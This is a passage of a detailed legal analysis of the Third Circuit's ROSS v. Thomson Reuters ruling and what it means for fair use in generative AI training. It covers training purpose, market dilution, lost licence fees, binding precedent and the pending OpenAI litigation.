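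| Music generator trained on recordings | Giving people music to listen to, as recordings do | Teaching software how descriptions relate to sounds | Probably favors the copyright owner |

All three developers share a purpose with the works they copied under the broad descriptions, but none does under the narrow ones. The Third Circuit's test distinguishes between the developers because it is based on what each product is for, as shown by evidence such as advertisements and what customers do with the product.

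The legal chatbot is the easiest case because it explains points of law, as headnotes do, and its developer could have used the same free opinions that ROSS passed over.

How a judge describes the purpose of training matters most for a general chatbot. "Giving people something to read" is true of novels and chatbots, but also of tax forms, so it is too broad to help a judge much, and most customers don't use a general chatbot as they would a novel. The developer's position would weaken if it also sold a subscription service that wrote full-length romances to order. That service would share its purpose with the romances in the training data, and the judge would have to decide how much one competing use matters when the same copies also support thousands of others.

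The music generator has only one purpose, and recordings share it. Its developer could repeat Alsup's comparison and say that every musician learns by listening to other people's records. That is the best argument available, but to accept it the judge would have to excuse a purpose that the product shares with the originals. The developer would also have difficulty proving that it needed to copy protected recordings without permission. Copyright in the United States has expired on recordings published before 1926, and a generator trained only on those would have learned from scratchy recordings of dance bands and opera singers. But the developer could look for licences, since the Copyright Alliance's brief lists recent deals between major record labels and AI music companies, including Stability AI and Klay.

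## Whether competition from AI output counts as harm

In the same week of June 2025, Judges Alsup and Chhabria each found that training a language model on books was highly transformative, but they disagreed about whether competition from AI-written books counts as harm. Chhabria thought that authors could still defeat a fair use defence by showing that such books would crowd out their own, while Alsup saw no more harm in that than in teaching schoolchildren to write well.

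Whether competition from AI output counts as harm is a question under the fourth fair use factor, the effect of the copying on the market for the work. ROSS tried to take customers from a single product, Westlaw, so the Third Circuit didn't have to decide whether it counts as harm when a model's output takes a few sales from each of a million books.

### Three ways to lose a sale

A hypothetical guide to walking in Vermont sells 10,000 copies a year and earns its author $2 a copy. A developer trains a chatbot on it without permission, along with most other walking guides, and the next year the guide sells 7,000 copies. Suppose someone could trace the cause of each of the 3,000 lost sales.

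| What the lost buyers did instead (all figures invented) | Copies lost | Royalties lost |
|---|---|---|
| Got the chatbot to print the guide's chapters almost word for word | 200 | $400 |
| Asked the chatbot for routes, which it described in its own words | 800 | $1,600 |
| Bought one of 400 new guides that people had written with the chatbot, none of which copied anything | 2,000 | $4,000 |

The 200 lost sales are easy to count as harm because the chatbot's output included the author's own text. The 800 were lost to market substitution without copied wording, since these walkers used the developer's product instead of the guide. The 2,000 were lost to market dilution, the harm that occurs when large numbers of generated works lower sales of human ones. Each new guide reduced the author's sales by only five, and the developer didn't publish any of these guides.

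These figures don't show how much harm the copying did, because some of those walkers would have turned to a chatbot anyway. If the developer had left out this one guide, the chatbot could have learned the same routes from the others. If the author would still have lost 2,750 sales, then copying this guide caused 250 of the 3,000 lost sales. If the developer had left out every unlicensed guide, the chatbot would still have had public maps and park websites to learn from. If the author would have lost 1,200 sales in that case, then copying all the guides caused 1,800 of the lost sales.

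A developer will argue for the 250 lost sales, because the Copyright Act has judges consider the effect of the use on the market for "the copyrighted work", in the singular. The author will argue for the 1,800, with some support from *Campbell*, where the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. But that instruction fits many people copying one song more naturally than one company copying every walking guide. The full 3,000 is too high on either view, since a lawfully trained chatbot would have taken some of those sales.

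### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries and training its Llama models on them. Both sides asked Chhabria to rule on fair use without a trial, and on June 25, 2025, he ruled for Meta on the training claim. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he considered the use so transformative that the authors had to win decisively on market harm.

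The authors suing Meta had very little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. They argued that it could reproduce passages from them, but in tests it produced no more than about 50 words of any book, even in response to prompts designed to extract the text. That is too little to replace buying the book. They also claimed lost licence fees, which Judge Chhabria refused to count as harm. They barely mentioned market dilution, the argument he thought might have won, and gave no evidence of how Llama's output would affect their sales. Meta submitted an economist's analysis that found no sign Llama had reduced those sales. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but since it had produced evidence of no harm and the authors had produced none to the contrary, Chhabria saw nothing for a jury to decide.

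He then explained at length how other authors might win. He reasoned that a reader who buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person has replaced one with the other, even if the two don't share a sentence. Earlier fair use cases had given judges little reason to worry about this, because a copier who wrote a parody or a rival video game added only one or a few works to the market. A language model lets one person produce enormous numbers of competing books with very little time or effort. Chhabria said it "can't be right" that copying to build such a model is fair merely because the competing works don't infringe (quoted in Jahner, 2026, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*).

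He expected the harm to vary widely by type of book. People who want to read Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson will probably still buy it, but a lesser-known biography of Johnson could lose many of its readers to AI-generated books, as could ordinary romances and spy novels. This competition might hardly affect an established writer such as Agatha Christie, but it might keep a new writer of similar talent from selling enough books to continue writing.

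Judge Chhabria's opinion in Kadrey v. Meta is the most detailed judicial defence of the dilution theory, but it is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Meta won, so Chhabria didn't need to decide whether dilution counts as harm, and his discussion of it is best read as dictum. He was also predicting what evidence would show if someone gathered it. He stressed that his ruling affected only thirteen authors, who had "made the wrong arguments", and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful in general.

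### The Copyright Office's position

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, took a view similar to Chhabria's. In a pre-publication report on generative AI training released on May 9, 2025, it warned that the speed and scale of AI generation pose a serious risk of diluting markets for the kinds of works that developers train on. Authors would face more competition for each sale, and readers would have more trouble finding their books. The Office gave the example of thousands of generated romances reducing sales of the human-written romances in the training data. It also mentioned music services that pay artists from a shared pool, where each stream of a generated song leaves less for everyone else.

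The Office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory". Its main legal argument was that the Copyright Act refers to the "effect" of a use on the market, without limiting the word to sales lost to infringing copies. That is a fair reading of the text, but it leaves causation open because the effect still has to come from the copying.

Judges may follow the report if it persuades them, but they don't have to. The White House dismissed the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out, and she sued to challenge the dismissal. A developer's lawyer could bring up the dispute, though it doesn't affect the strength of the report's legal argument.

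### The objections to dilution

Rebecca Tushnet, one of the professors who supported ROSS, thinks Chhabria and Bibas both made the mistake of counting competition from non-infringing output as harm. "Historically, what we're concerned with is competition from substantially similar works," Tushnet told Jahner. *Sega v. Accolade* supports her view well, because the Ninth Circuit treated Accolade's rival games as a benefit that copyright exists to encourage. Under Chhabria's reasoning, enough of those games might have counted as harm.

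Others fear what dilution would do outside AI. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Anna Kang, 2026) describes a brief in which Authors Alliance warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". For example, a university might scan thousands of local histories so that scholars can search them, and the scholars might then write hundreds of new ones that take some sales from the older books. Most people would be glad of the new books, and it would be strange if each good one weakened the case for fair use of the old ones. A judge could avoid this result by reserving dilution for cases on the scale of a language model, but would have to explain where that scale begins.

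*Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), by Wayne Brough of the R Street Institute, objects in its subtitle that "Competition Is Not Infringement". That is true, but it doesn't answer Chhabria. The authors who sued Meta claim that it infringed by copying their books, and competition is relevant only to Meta's defense that the copying was fair. If judges could consider only sales lost to infringing output, the fourth factor would have little effect in cases about hidden copies, where there is often no such output.

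Sag makes a better objection in his brief in the OpenAI litigation, where he argues that individual rights are a poor fit for "speculative collective harms". The walking guide's author owns one copyright and lost 250 sales from the copying of that book, mostly because people got the chatbot to print its chapters. The larger loss came from the copying of hundreds of guides that belong to other people. A class action could bring many of those owners into one case, but someone would still have to work out how much of the competing output came from the copying and how much from the technology. Sag accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances, so he isn't asking judges to ignore all harm that doesn't involve a copied passage.

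### What the ROSS ruling adds

The Third Circuit found market harm under the fourth fair use factor, as Brinsa noted. The finding matters to developers because ROSS's customers saw only judicial opinions, so none of them left Westlaw for a copy of a headnote.

In the Third Circuit, then, a competing product can cause harm that counts even if none of what it gives users is copied. Tushnet had criticized Bibas for taking this position. Sag also thought ROSS should have won, but he wrote in 2025 that Bibas's finding of market harm "may not be entirely unreasonable", given that ROSS explicitly intended to compete with Westlaw.

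The ruling would help the author of the walking guide argue harm from the 800 walkers who asked the chatbot for routes, particularly if the developer advertised the chatbot as a replacement for guidebooks. It would help much less with the 2,000 who bought generated guides. ROSS sold the competing product itself and aimed it at one rival, while a chatbot's developer doesn't choose what its customers write and may never have heard of the books their work competes with. ROSS's engine also added no new works to the market, so the judges had no flood of new works to consider. Tushnet had told Jahner before the ruling that dilution doesn't really apply to ROSS, because its output was legal opinions without copyright protection.

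An author could still try to build on the ruling by arguing that if non-infringing output can do harm when one rival takes 2,000 customers, it can also do harm when 400 rivals take five each, since the author's royalties are the same either way. This argument is reasonable, and the Third Circuit did not rule it out. But the court could infer ROSS's effect on Westlaw from ROSS's advertisements, its executives' hopes and the law firms that switched. An author who complains of 400 rivals has no such evidence and will need an economist to show their combined effect.

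The ruling therefore supports treating substitution as harm, even when the competing product's output copies nothing. For claims of market dilution, it removes the objection that such output can never matter, but authors must still prove that the copying caused their losses.

### The evidence of lost sales and traffic

That proof has been hard to produce. In the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, the authors had a damages expert, Michael Lasinski, and a study of market dilution. In a one-paragraph order on October 6, 2026, Judge Sidney Stein struck Lasinski's supplemental report and barred the authors from relying on the study (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). The order doesn't settle whether dilution counts as harm, but it leaves these authors with less of the evidence a plaintiff needs to avoid the result in *Kadrey*.

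The most specific figures come from websites that depend on search engines. Chegg, which sells homework help, sued Google in February 2025 over the AI summaries that appear above search results. Chegg reported that its non-subscriber traffic in January was 49% lower than a year earlier. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued that September and alleged that its revenue from shopping links had dropped by more than a third from its peak. Both companies sued mainly under competition law, and neither figure isolates the effect of the summaries. Chegg was also losing students to ChatGPT.

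A Pew Research Center study had a better design. It tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, covering nearly 69,000 Google searches. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, and said its total clicks to websites had stayed fairly stable. Its criticism of the comparison has some merit, because Google doesn't add summaries at random. A question such as "how long to boil an egg" is likely to get a summary and also needs no further reading.

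Even if the summaries caused the whole difference in Pew's figures, that would be little evidence about the effects of training. A search engine can fetch a newspaper's article when someone asks a question and summarize it. The newspaper would lose the reader's visit even if the model had never trained on its articles. News publishers may have a strong claim over that kind of summary, but it is a different use from the one in the ROSS case.

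For books, the most relevant evidence comes from an October 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. Writers with graduate training and three leading AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who wrote them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts among the readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers further trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing. The odds ratio in favor of the AI was about 8 for style and 1.9 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference. The extra training and the writing together cost a median of $81 per author.

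This experiment comes closer than sales figures to isolating the effect of the copying, because the researchers tested models with and without the extra training on an author's books. But a developer could easily answer that nobody in the experiment bought anything, that a 450-word passage isn't a novel, and that training a general model on millions of books is different from tuning one to imitate a single writer. The experiment would be most useful as evidence against a service that sells imitations of named authors.

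In another study, Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam examined an online image marketplace before and after it began accepting AI-generated pictures. The supply of images rose sharply, and the number of human-made ones fell. Both changes fit the theory of market dilution, but buyers also gained from the wider choice, which a developer would call ordinary competition. The study can't show how many artists would have left if the image generators had trained only on licensed pictures.

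When the evidence is this thin, much depends on who has to supply it. The lack of evidence hurt the copyright owners in *Kadrey* and the UpCodes case, though ASTM, which sued UpCodes, had the harder task of seeking an early injunction. In his 2025 ruling against ROSS, Bibas held the lack of evidence against the company. A developer sued in Delaware would do better to commission its own study, as Meta did, than to rely on the author's lack of one.

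## Whether lost training licence fees count as harm

Copyright owners who can't prove that AI output reduced their sales can instead claim the loss of the fee a developer would have paid for permission to train. That loss is easier to calculate. In November 2024, HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors $2,500 each to let a technology company train on one of their books for three years. The invented walking guide's author, who earns $2 a copy, could cite that offer to claim the equivalent of 1,250 lost sales without proving that any sale was lost. But a developer owes the fee only if it needs permission, which is the question a fair use case has to decide.

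### What the Third Circuit reportedly found

Mills quotes the court as finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". According to Mills, the court noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its AI products on its own headnotes, and said that the lack of licences to other companies did not mean there was no market.

Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That is much broader than the quoted sentence, which is about headnotes. A lost fee is also only one kind of harm under one of the four fair use factors. Montgomery-Reeves did not mention a licence market when summarizing the result, and Brinsa attributes the finding on the fourth factor to direct substitution. Mills also seems to say that the Third Circuit affirmed Judge Alsup's ruling on Anthropic, a California decision that the Third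 Circuit has no power to review.

The finding is therefore best treated as a second reason for the court's conclusion on the fourth factor, because ROSS's attempt to replace Westlaw was enough to decide it. A developer could call the finding dictum on that basis. A copyright owner could answer that when a federal court gives two independent reasons for a result, later courts generally treat both as binding. Even then, the finding concerns the market for licensing headnotes as training data, and a novelist would still have to prove that a similar market exists for novels.

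The Third Circuit seems to have relied on more evidence than Judge Bibas did. In a passage that Sag quotes, Bibas said it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own tools on the headnotes, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that he ruled this way partly because ROSS had not produced enough evidence that no potential licence market existed. Such an absence is hard to prove, since almost any material might find a buyer one day.

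At the June 2026 hearing, ROSS argued that there was no such market because it was "the only one[]" that had used headnotes for AI, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters's own AI search function is good evidence against that claim. Thomson Reuters also pointed out that ROSS had paid a third party, LegalEase, after being refused a licence. This is weaker evidence because LegalEase had no right to license Westlaw's headnotes, so ROSS's million dollars paid for the labour of writing memos. The payment shows that ROSS valued training data, but not what anyone would pay for permission to copy a headnote.

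The judges also drew an analogy to *Video Pipeline v. Buena Vista* (2003), which may help explain why an owner's use of its own work matters. Video Pipeline cut two-minute previews from Disney films and streamed them for online video shops. Disney used its own trailers to draw people to its websites, and the Third Circuit accepted this as evidence that previews had a market or other value that copying could harm. By the same reasoning, headnotes can have value as training material even if Thomson Reuters has never sold them for that purpose.

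But the headnotes can be valuable to Thomson Reuters without it having lost any licence fees. Thomson Reuters had refused to license ROSS, so it would not have collected a fee from ROSS. Any lost fees would have to come from other companies that might have paid for headnotes but would not if copying like ROSS's became common. Thomson Reuters's own use of the headnotes is weak evidence of how many such companies there are. It is stronger evidence that ROSS's copying threatened Thomson Reuters's own AI search business, which is much the same harm as the loss of Westlaw customers.

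Timing is another difficulty, because a market that "is rapidly developing" in 2026 may not have been foreseeable when ROSS copied the headnotes. It did so before Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, when few publishers were selling text for training and ChatGPT was still two and a half years away. The fourth factor covers potential markets, so ROSS couldn't win just by showing that nobody was selling yet. But a developer who copied books in 2019 has a better argument than one who did so in 2025, when publishers were advertising licences.

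### Why the argument is circular

A novelist could post a price of $50 a line for quotations, then claim to have lost $300 when a critic quotes six lines of the novel in a newspaper review without paying.

The critic needed permission, and so owed the $300, only if quoting the lines wasn't fair use. A judge who counts the $300 against fair use has already assumed that it wasn't. If judges could do this, the fourth factor would favor the owner in every case, because anyone who relies on fair use has avoided paying a fee the owner could have charged.

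The critic's obvious reply, that the novelist lost nothing because a fair user owes nothing, is also circular because it assumes the use was fair. The judge needs a reason to count or ignore the $300 that doesn't already assume an answer to whether the use was fair.

### How courts have tried to escape

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the Second Circuit looked at the existing market to decide whether lost licence fees counted as harm. A Texaco scientist had photocopied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*. Publishers seldom sold single articles, but they had set up the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold companies permission to photocopy. The court said that judges should count lost fees only from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". Photocopying licences qualified because companies were already buying them.

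Under this test, the novelist's $300 doesn't count as harm, since critics don't customarily pay to quote a few lines and nobody expects them to start. The majority said that counting lost licence fees would be circular only if the availability of a licence decided the whole case. It thought copying without paying was less fair when there was a convenient way to pay. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the market for photocopying licences depended on courts first deciding that photocopying was not fair use.

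Jacobs's objection is stronger for a new market than for an old one, because whether training licences are "likely to be developed" depends partly on how judges rule. Developers will buy licences and the market will grow if judges hold that training requires permission, but many developers will stop paying if judges hold that it is fair use.

The Second Circuit reasoned differently in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). An illustrated history of the Grateful Dead reproduced seven concert images at reduced size on a timeline of the band's career. The publisher had tried to license them, but the two sides couldn't agree on a price. The court held that the use was transformative and that an owner suffers no market harm from losing fees for a transformative use, even if the publisher was willing to pay them.

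*Texaco* and *Bill Graham* are consistent if a court considers the purpose of the copying first. The court in *Texaco* had found that the scientist's photocopies served much the same purpose as the originals, so it could then ask whether a market for them existed. In *Bill Graham*, the new purpose made the existence of a market irrelevant. Starting with purpose avoids circular reasoning because a judge can decide what a copy is for without knowing whether anyone sells permission to make it.

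The drawback is that a court's finding on the first factor, the purpose of the use, then largely determines its finding on the fourth, market harm. Lost licence fees may count against a developer that loses on the first factor, but they don't count at all if it wins on that factor. In that case the size of the licensing market hardly matters, even if publishers are earning billions of dollars from it.

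### The California rulings

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about competition from AI-written books, but they agreed that lost training licence fees don't count as harm. Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop and still rejected the authors' claim, writing that such a market is "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". He gave little explanation. Chhabria reasoned that if lost fees for licensing a transformative use counted as harm, the fourth factor would favor the copyright owner every time.

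Chhabria's rule is consistent with what the Third Circuit reportedly found. It excludes lost licence fees only when the use is transformative, and the Third Circuit had found ROSS's use barely transformative. Chhabria could therefore have applied his rule to ROSS and counted the lost fees.

Alsup's sentence is harder to reconcile because he wrote about training language models in general. But he had already found the training before him transformative, and nothing in his opinion suggests that he would protect a company that trained a legal search engine to replace Westlaw. If the courts disagree, it is about how to describe the purpose of training. They would conflict over licence fees only if a court read the ROSS ruling to mean that a developing market counts against every developer, whatever its purpose. Mills reads the ruling that way, but the sentence Mills quotes is narrower.

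### The Copyright Office's view of licensing

In its May 2025 report, the Copyright Office tied the answer mainly to whether developers could realistically buy permission, while Chhabria tied it to the purpose of the copying. The Office said that lost licensing opportunities weigh against fair use where training licences are available or likely to be feasible, but that the fourth factor may favor the developer where the barriers to licensing can't be overcome.

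Under the Office's approach, the answer would depend on the kind of work. A developer can license a large catalogue of recordings by negotiating with a few record companies, but it can't easily find the owners of millions of old blog posts. Books fall somewhere in between. When Meta approached publishers about licences, it found that the right to license a book for training often belonged to the author, and no organization existed to sell those rights collectively. The Office recommended letting the market develop without government intervention for now, and considering collective licensing if the market failed in particular sectors.

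This is a sensible way to decide whether a market can work, but it doesn't answer Jacobs's objection. Companies set up licensing organizations when they expect buyers, and there will be more buyers if courts require payment.

### The licence deals

By the time the Third Circuit ruled, copyright owners could point to a substantial trade in training licences. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, the Writers Guild of America West and others had already told the court in a joint brief that ROSS's use undermined "an Established Licensing Market for AI-Training Data" (AI Coalition for Data Integrity). The court's reported phrase, "rapidly developing", is more cautious, and the deals of 2025 and 2026 suggest it is more accurate.

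| Date | Seller and buyer | What the buyer gets | Public price | Was the seller suing the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to April 2025 | Wiley, an academic publisher, and AI developers | Books and other academic material | $40 million in total | No known suit |
| May 2025 | *The New York Times* and Amazon | Articles for training and for display in products such as Alexa | Reportedly $20–25 million a year | No |
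| October 2025 | Universal Music and Udio | Music for a licensed song generator | Undisclosed | Yes, and the deal settled the suit |
| November 2025 | Warner Music and Suno | Music for licensed song generators | Undisclosed | Yes, and the deal settled the suit |
| January 2026 (announced) | Wikimedia and companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Fast, structured feeds of Wikipedia | Undisclosed | No |
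| March 2026 | News Corp and Meta | US and British journalism for Meta's AI products | Reportedly up to $50 million a year | No |

The two music deals are the weakest evidence of a working market. A company facing damages on thousands of songs may pay for a licence even if it thinks it would probably win at trial. In 2007, the legal scholar James Gibson described how such payments can shrink fair use without any judge deciding that it should shrink. Cautious companies pay for uses that may well be fair, owners then cite the payments as proof of a market, and the next company has even more reason to pay.

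Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text under its open licence, so the companies that have deals with Wikimedia are mainly buying speed, reliability and a convenient format. News publishers also sell things that a developer can't get by copying old web pages, such as new articles as they appear and the right to show excerpts to users. Amazon's payment to the *Times* covers display as well as training, and the public figure is a total for both. Treating the whole sum as the price of training would overstate the lost training fees.

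Still, fear of a lawsuit doesn't explain every licensing deal. Wiley sold access to its books without suing its known customers. Meta signed with News Corp nine months after Chhabria ruled that training on the thirteen authors' books was fair. Meta may have wanted fresh news or worried about an appeal, but it was willing to pay for material it might have been able to use for free. Academic books, news and music now have repeat sellers and several buyers, so a developer would struggle to argue in 2026 that a market in these materials is only theoretical.

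There is much less evidence about individual authors and most of the web. HarperCollins's offer covered selected nonfiction, and the fee for those books is a poor guide to what a developer would pay for an out-of-print novel or a gardening blog. The deals also don't show that anyone could license everything a leading model is trained on.

### What a generative AI plaintiff would have to show

A plaintiff who wants to use this part of the ROSS ruling should first address the purpose of the developer's training. Under both California decisions, lost licence fees don't count if the judge finds the training highly transformative, and the Third Circuit reportedly counted them only after finding that ROSS's use was not. The plaintiff could still rely on the Copyright Office to argue that the fees count even if the training is highly transformative, but Thomson Reuters didn't need the court to go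 that far.

The plaintiff would then need evidence of a market for the same kind of work and the same kind of use. A licence to train on medical textbooks, unlike a licence to display headlines, is useful evidence for a medical publisher. The best evidence would be licences sold to developers the publisher had never threatened to sue, with training priced separately from access and display. The defendant's emails could also help, particularly if its engineers had asked for the plaintiff's material and its managers had discussed what to pay. The plaintiff should also show that such licences were being sold, or were likely to be, when the developer copied the work.

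The developer has the burden of proof, but Sterne Kessler reports that the appeals judges questioned whether that burden should drive the analysis of market harm. A plaintiff with real sales figures would be unwise to omit them and rely on the developer's failure to disprove the market.

Lost licence fees would matter most when the developer doesn't compete with the copyright owner. Thomson Reuters hardly needed them, because Ross competed with it. Texaco, by contrast, sold oil and had no plans to sell journals like the publishers who sued it. Similarly, an insurer might copy a publisher's tax guides to train an AI assistant that answers the same questions as the guides, but only for the insurer's own staff. If the publisher already sells training licences to other insurers, the lost fee may be the clearest harm it can prove.

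## Which courts must follow the ruling and which cases will test it

The Third Circuit issued its ROSS ruling as a precedential opinion, which courts in its region, or circuit, must follow in later cases. The ruling can therefore help a copyright owner much more in Philadelphia, which is in the Third Circuit, than in San Francisco, which is not.

### Where the ruling binds

Trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands must apply the holding even if they think it is wrong, and so must later three-judge panels of the Third Circuit. A later panel can decide that its case differs on the facts, but only the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress can overturn the rule. The ROSS panel was under the same constraint after another panel decided the UpCodes case on April 7, 2026. Twenty days later, the court ordered ROSS and Thomson Reuters to explain how that decision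 affected their appeal.

Judges outside the Third Circuit may follow the ruling if it persuades them. Suppose two medical publishers sue the same chatbot company over copied drug summaries, one in Philadelphia and the other in San Francisco. The Philadelphia judge has to ask what the finished product is for and count each summary as a whole work, but the San Francisco judge can decline to follow the ruling if it is unconvincing.

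Copyright owners have filed most of the generative AI suits in New York and California, where judges must follow older precedents from their own circuits. Those precedents differ most from the Third Circuit's ruling on the third fair use factor, the amount taken. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit gave less weight to how much Google had copied than to how much of it the public could see. That decision binds Judge Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI cases in Manhattan. The Third Circuit counted whole headnotes against ROSS even though no customer saw one. A developer whose chatbot never prints long passages could therefore do better on this factor in New York than in Delaware for the same copying.

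California judges have to follow *Sega* and *Connectix*, in which the Ninth Circuit excused copying that led to competing products. The Third Circuit read those cases as being about copying that was necessary, and California judges could adopt that reading but don't have to.

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so a copyright owner who favors the ROSS ruling can usually sue them there, but keeping the case there is harder. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the image-generator company Stability AI in Delaware in February 2023. After more than two years of arguing over jurisdiction, Getty dropped the suit and filed again in California in August 2025. That move took the generative AI case most similar to ROSS's out of the Third Circuit.

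### A Delaware suit in a New York court

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag and IGN, also chose Delaware when it sued OpenAI in April 2025. A panel of federal judges that groups related cases soon sent the suit to Stein in New York, to join the others against OpenAI. Thomson Reuters had won in Delaware two months before Ziff Davis sued, so it matters whether Third Circuit law still applies to the case in New York.

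The transfer almost certainly did not bind Stein to the Third Circuit's ruling. In *Menowitz v. Brown* (1993), a securities case, the Second Circuit held that a court receiving a transferred case applies its own circuit's reading of federal law. It drew on a 1987 D.C. Circuit decision about the Korean airliner that the Soviet Union shot down, which said that the original circuit's view "merits close consideration" but does not bind. Copyright is federal law, so Stein can treat the ROSS opinion the same way in Ziff Davis's case as in the *New York Times*'s.

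But the transfer covers only the stages before trial. If Stein grants OpenAI summary judgment against Ziff Davis and that ends the case, any appeal goes to the Second Circuit. If part of the case survives, it must return to Delaware for trial unless the parties agree otherwise, and an appeal from that trial would go to the Third Circuit. The Delaware judge might hesitate to reopen anything Stein had decided, because judges usually leave earlier rulings in the same case alone. The Third Circuit would be less reluctant and would have to follow its own precedent. Ziff Davis could therefore still benefit from the ROSS ruling, but only after the case returned to Delaware.

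### Rehearing and the Supreme Court

Within days of losing, ROSS said it would ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). It then decided to ask the full Third Circuit to rehear the case first. PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026) records that Thomson Reuters did not oppose the extra time. ROSS filed its petition in November.

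*AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the full court refused on December 2 to rehear the case. The refusal leaves the panel's opinion in force, but it is weak evidence of what the other judges think of that opinion, because full appeals courts rehear very few cases and a judge who disagreed with the panel might still have preferred to wait for a case about a chatbot.

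ROSS's lawyer, Yaira Dubin, said that the company would ask the Supreme Court to take the case and that the ruling exposed AI developers to severe liability. ROSS has 90 days from the Third Circuit's refusal to rehear the case, so it must file by March 2, 2027, unless a justice extends the deadline by up to 60 days. If ROSS files in March and the justices agree to hear the case, they would normally hear argument in the term that starts in October 2027 and rule by the summer of 2028.

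The Supreme Court is unlikely to review the ruling. The justices hear about 60 cases a year out of several thousand petitions, and they look above all for questions on which appeals courts disagree. No other appeals court has yet ruled on AI training. ROSS can point to the Third Circuit's difference with the Second Circuit over the third fair use factor, but it would probably have lost even if it had won that factor. Judge Bibas found that factor in ROSS's favor and still rejected its fair use defense. The case is also unfinished, and the justices often prefer to wait for a final judgment.

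The federal government could improve ROSS's chances of Supreme Court review. When the justices are unsure about a petition, they sometimes ask for advice from the Solicitor General, who represents the government before them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government has already supported fair use for AI training in the New York litigation. But a Solicitor General who wanted a strong precedent for AI developers might still advise the justices to wait for a defendant with a general-purpose model, since ROSS built a closed search engine that its executives hoped would replace the plaintiff's product.

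If the Supreme Court declines to hear the case, the Third Circuit's ruling will be final for ROSS on the two questions the court answered. The Second and Ninth Circuits would remain free to disagree, because a refusal by the Supreme Court sets no precedent. Faisal's claim that the ruling would then be "the final word" therefore doesn't hold for those circuits.

### What Thomson Reuters and ROSS still have to settle

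The case returns to Delaware on December 9, seven days after the refusal of rehearing, unless ROSS persuades the appeals court to keep it while the Supreme Court considers a petition. Bibas paused the rest of the case in April 2025, and much of it is still unresolved.

| Unresolved matter | What a judge or jury would have to decide |
|---|---|
| 587 headnotes that Bibas examined but left for trial | Whether ROSS copied original material from each |
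| 554 headnotes with disputed copyrights | Whether a valid copyright covered them, and then whether ROSS infringed it |
| 18,403 headnotes outside the request for summary judgment | Whether each is original and whether ROSS copied it |
| The 2,243 headnotes in the ruling | Whether any of the copyrights had expired |
| The claim of interference with contracts | Whether ROSS wrongly caused others to break their agreements with Thomson Reuters |
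| Money | What ROSS owes |

The last of these could produce a dispute over whether the headnotes are separate works or parts of one compilation. The Copyright Act sets statutory damages per work but treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Thomson Reuters has a registered copyright in Westlaw and its content, including the headnotes. If each of the 2,243 headnotes counts separately, ROSS owes at least $1.68 million at the usual $750 minimum. If they all belong to a single compilation, statutory damages are capped at $150,000 and can reach that amount only if ROSS infringed wilfully.

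Thomson Reuters could point out that the appeals court treated each headnote as a complete work. ROSS could reply that the court was discussing fair use, and that Congress wrote a separate rule for damages. Appeals courts have disagreed about how to apply that rule to works with value of their own. Both companies may decide that the answer isn't worth the legal fees, since ROSS closed almost six years ago and Thomson Reuters already has the precedent it wanted.

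### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next important ruling will most likely come from the consolidated litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. It combines separate suits, including those filed by the Authors Guild in September 2023 and the *Times* that December. In September 2026, according to Hendrix, the parties asked Judge Stein to decide fair use without a trial. He accepted 56 outside briefs on November 6 and could rule at any time.

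The rule could save OpenAI billions of dollars, compared with perhaps a million for ROSS. Rijo reports that the news publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works. At the statutory minimum of $750 each, damages would total $8.1 billion, although OpenAI could contest how many works qualify and whether a whole newspaper edition counts as one compilation.

Stein has to address most of the questions the Third Circuit left open. OpenAI sells a general chatbot, so he must decide how to describe the purpose of a product with thousands of uses. The publishers say that it competes with their work, which raises the question of how much one competing use should count. He barred the authors from relying on their study of market dilution, so their case is a weak test of that theory. The evidence on licences is stronger, because news publishers have sold several. On licensing, Stein has to start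 from Second Circuit decisions such as *Texaco* and *Bill Graham*, and does not need the Third Circuit's finding about headnotes.

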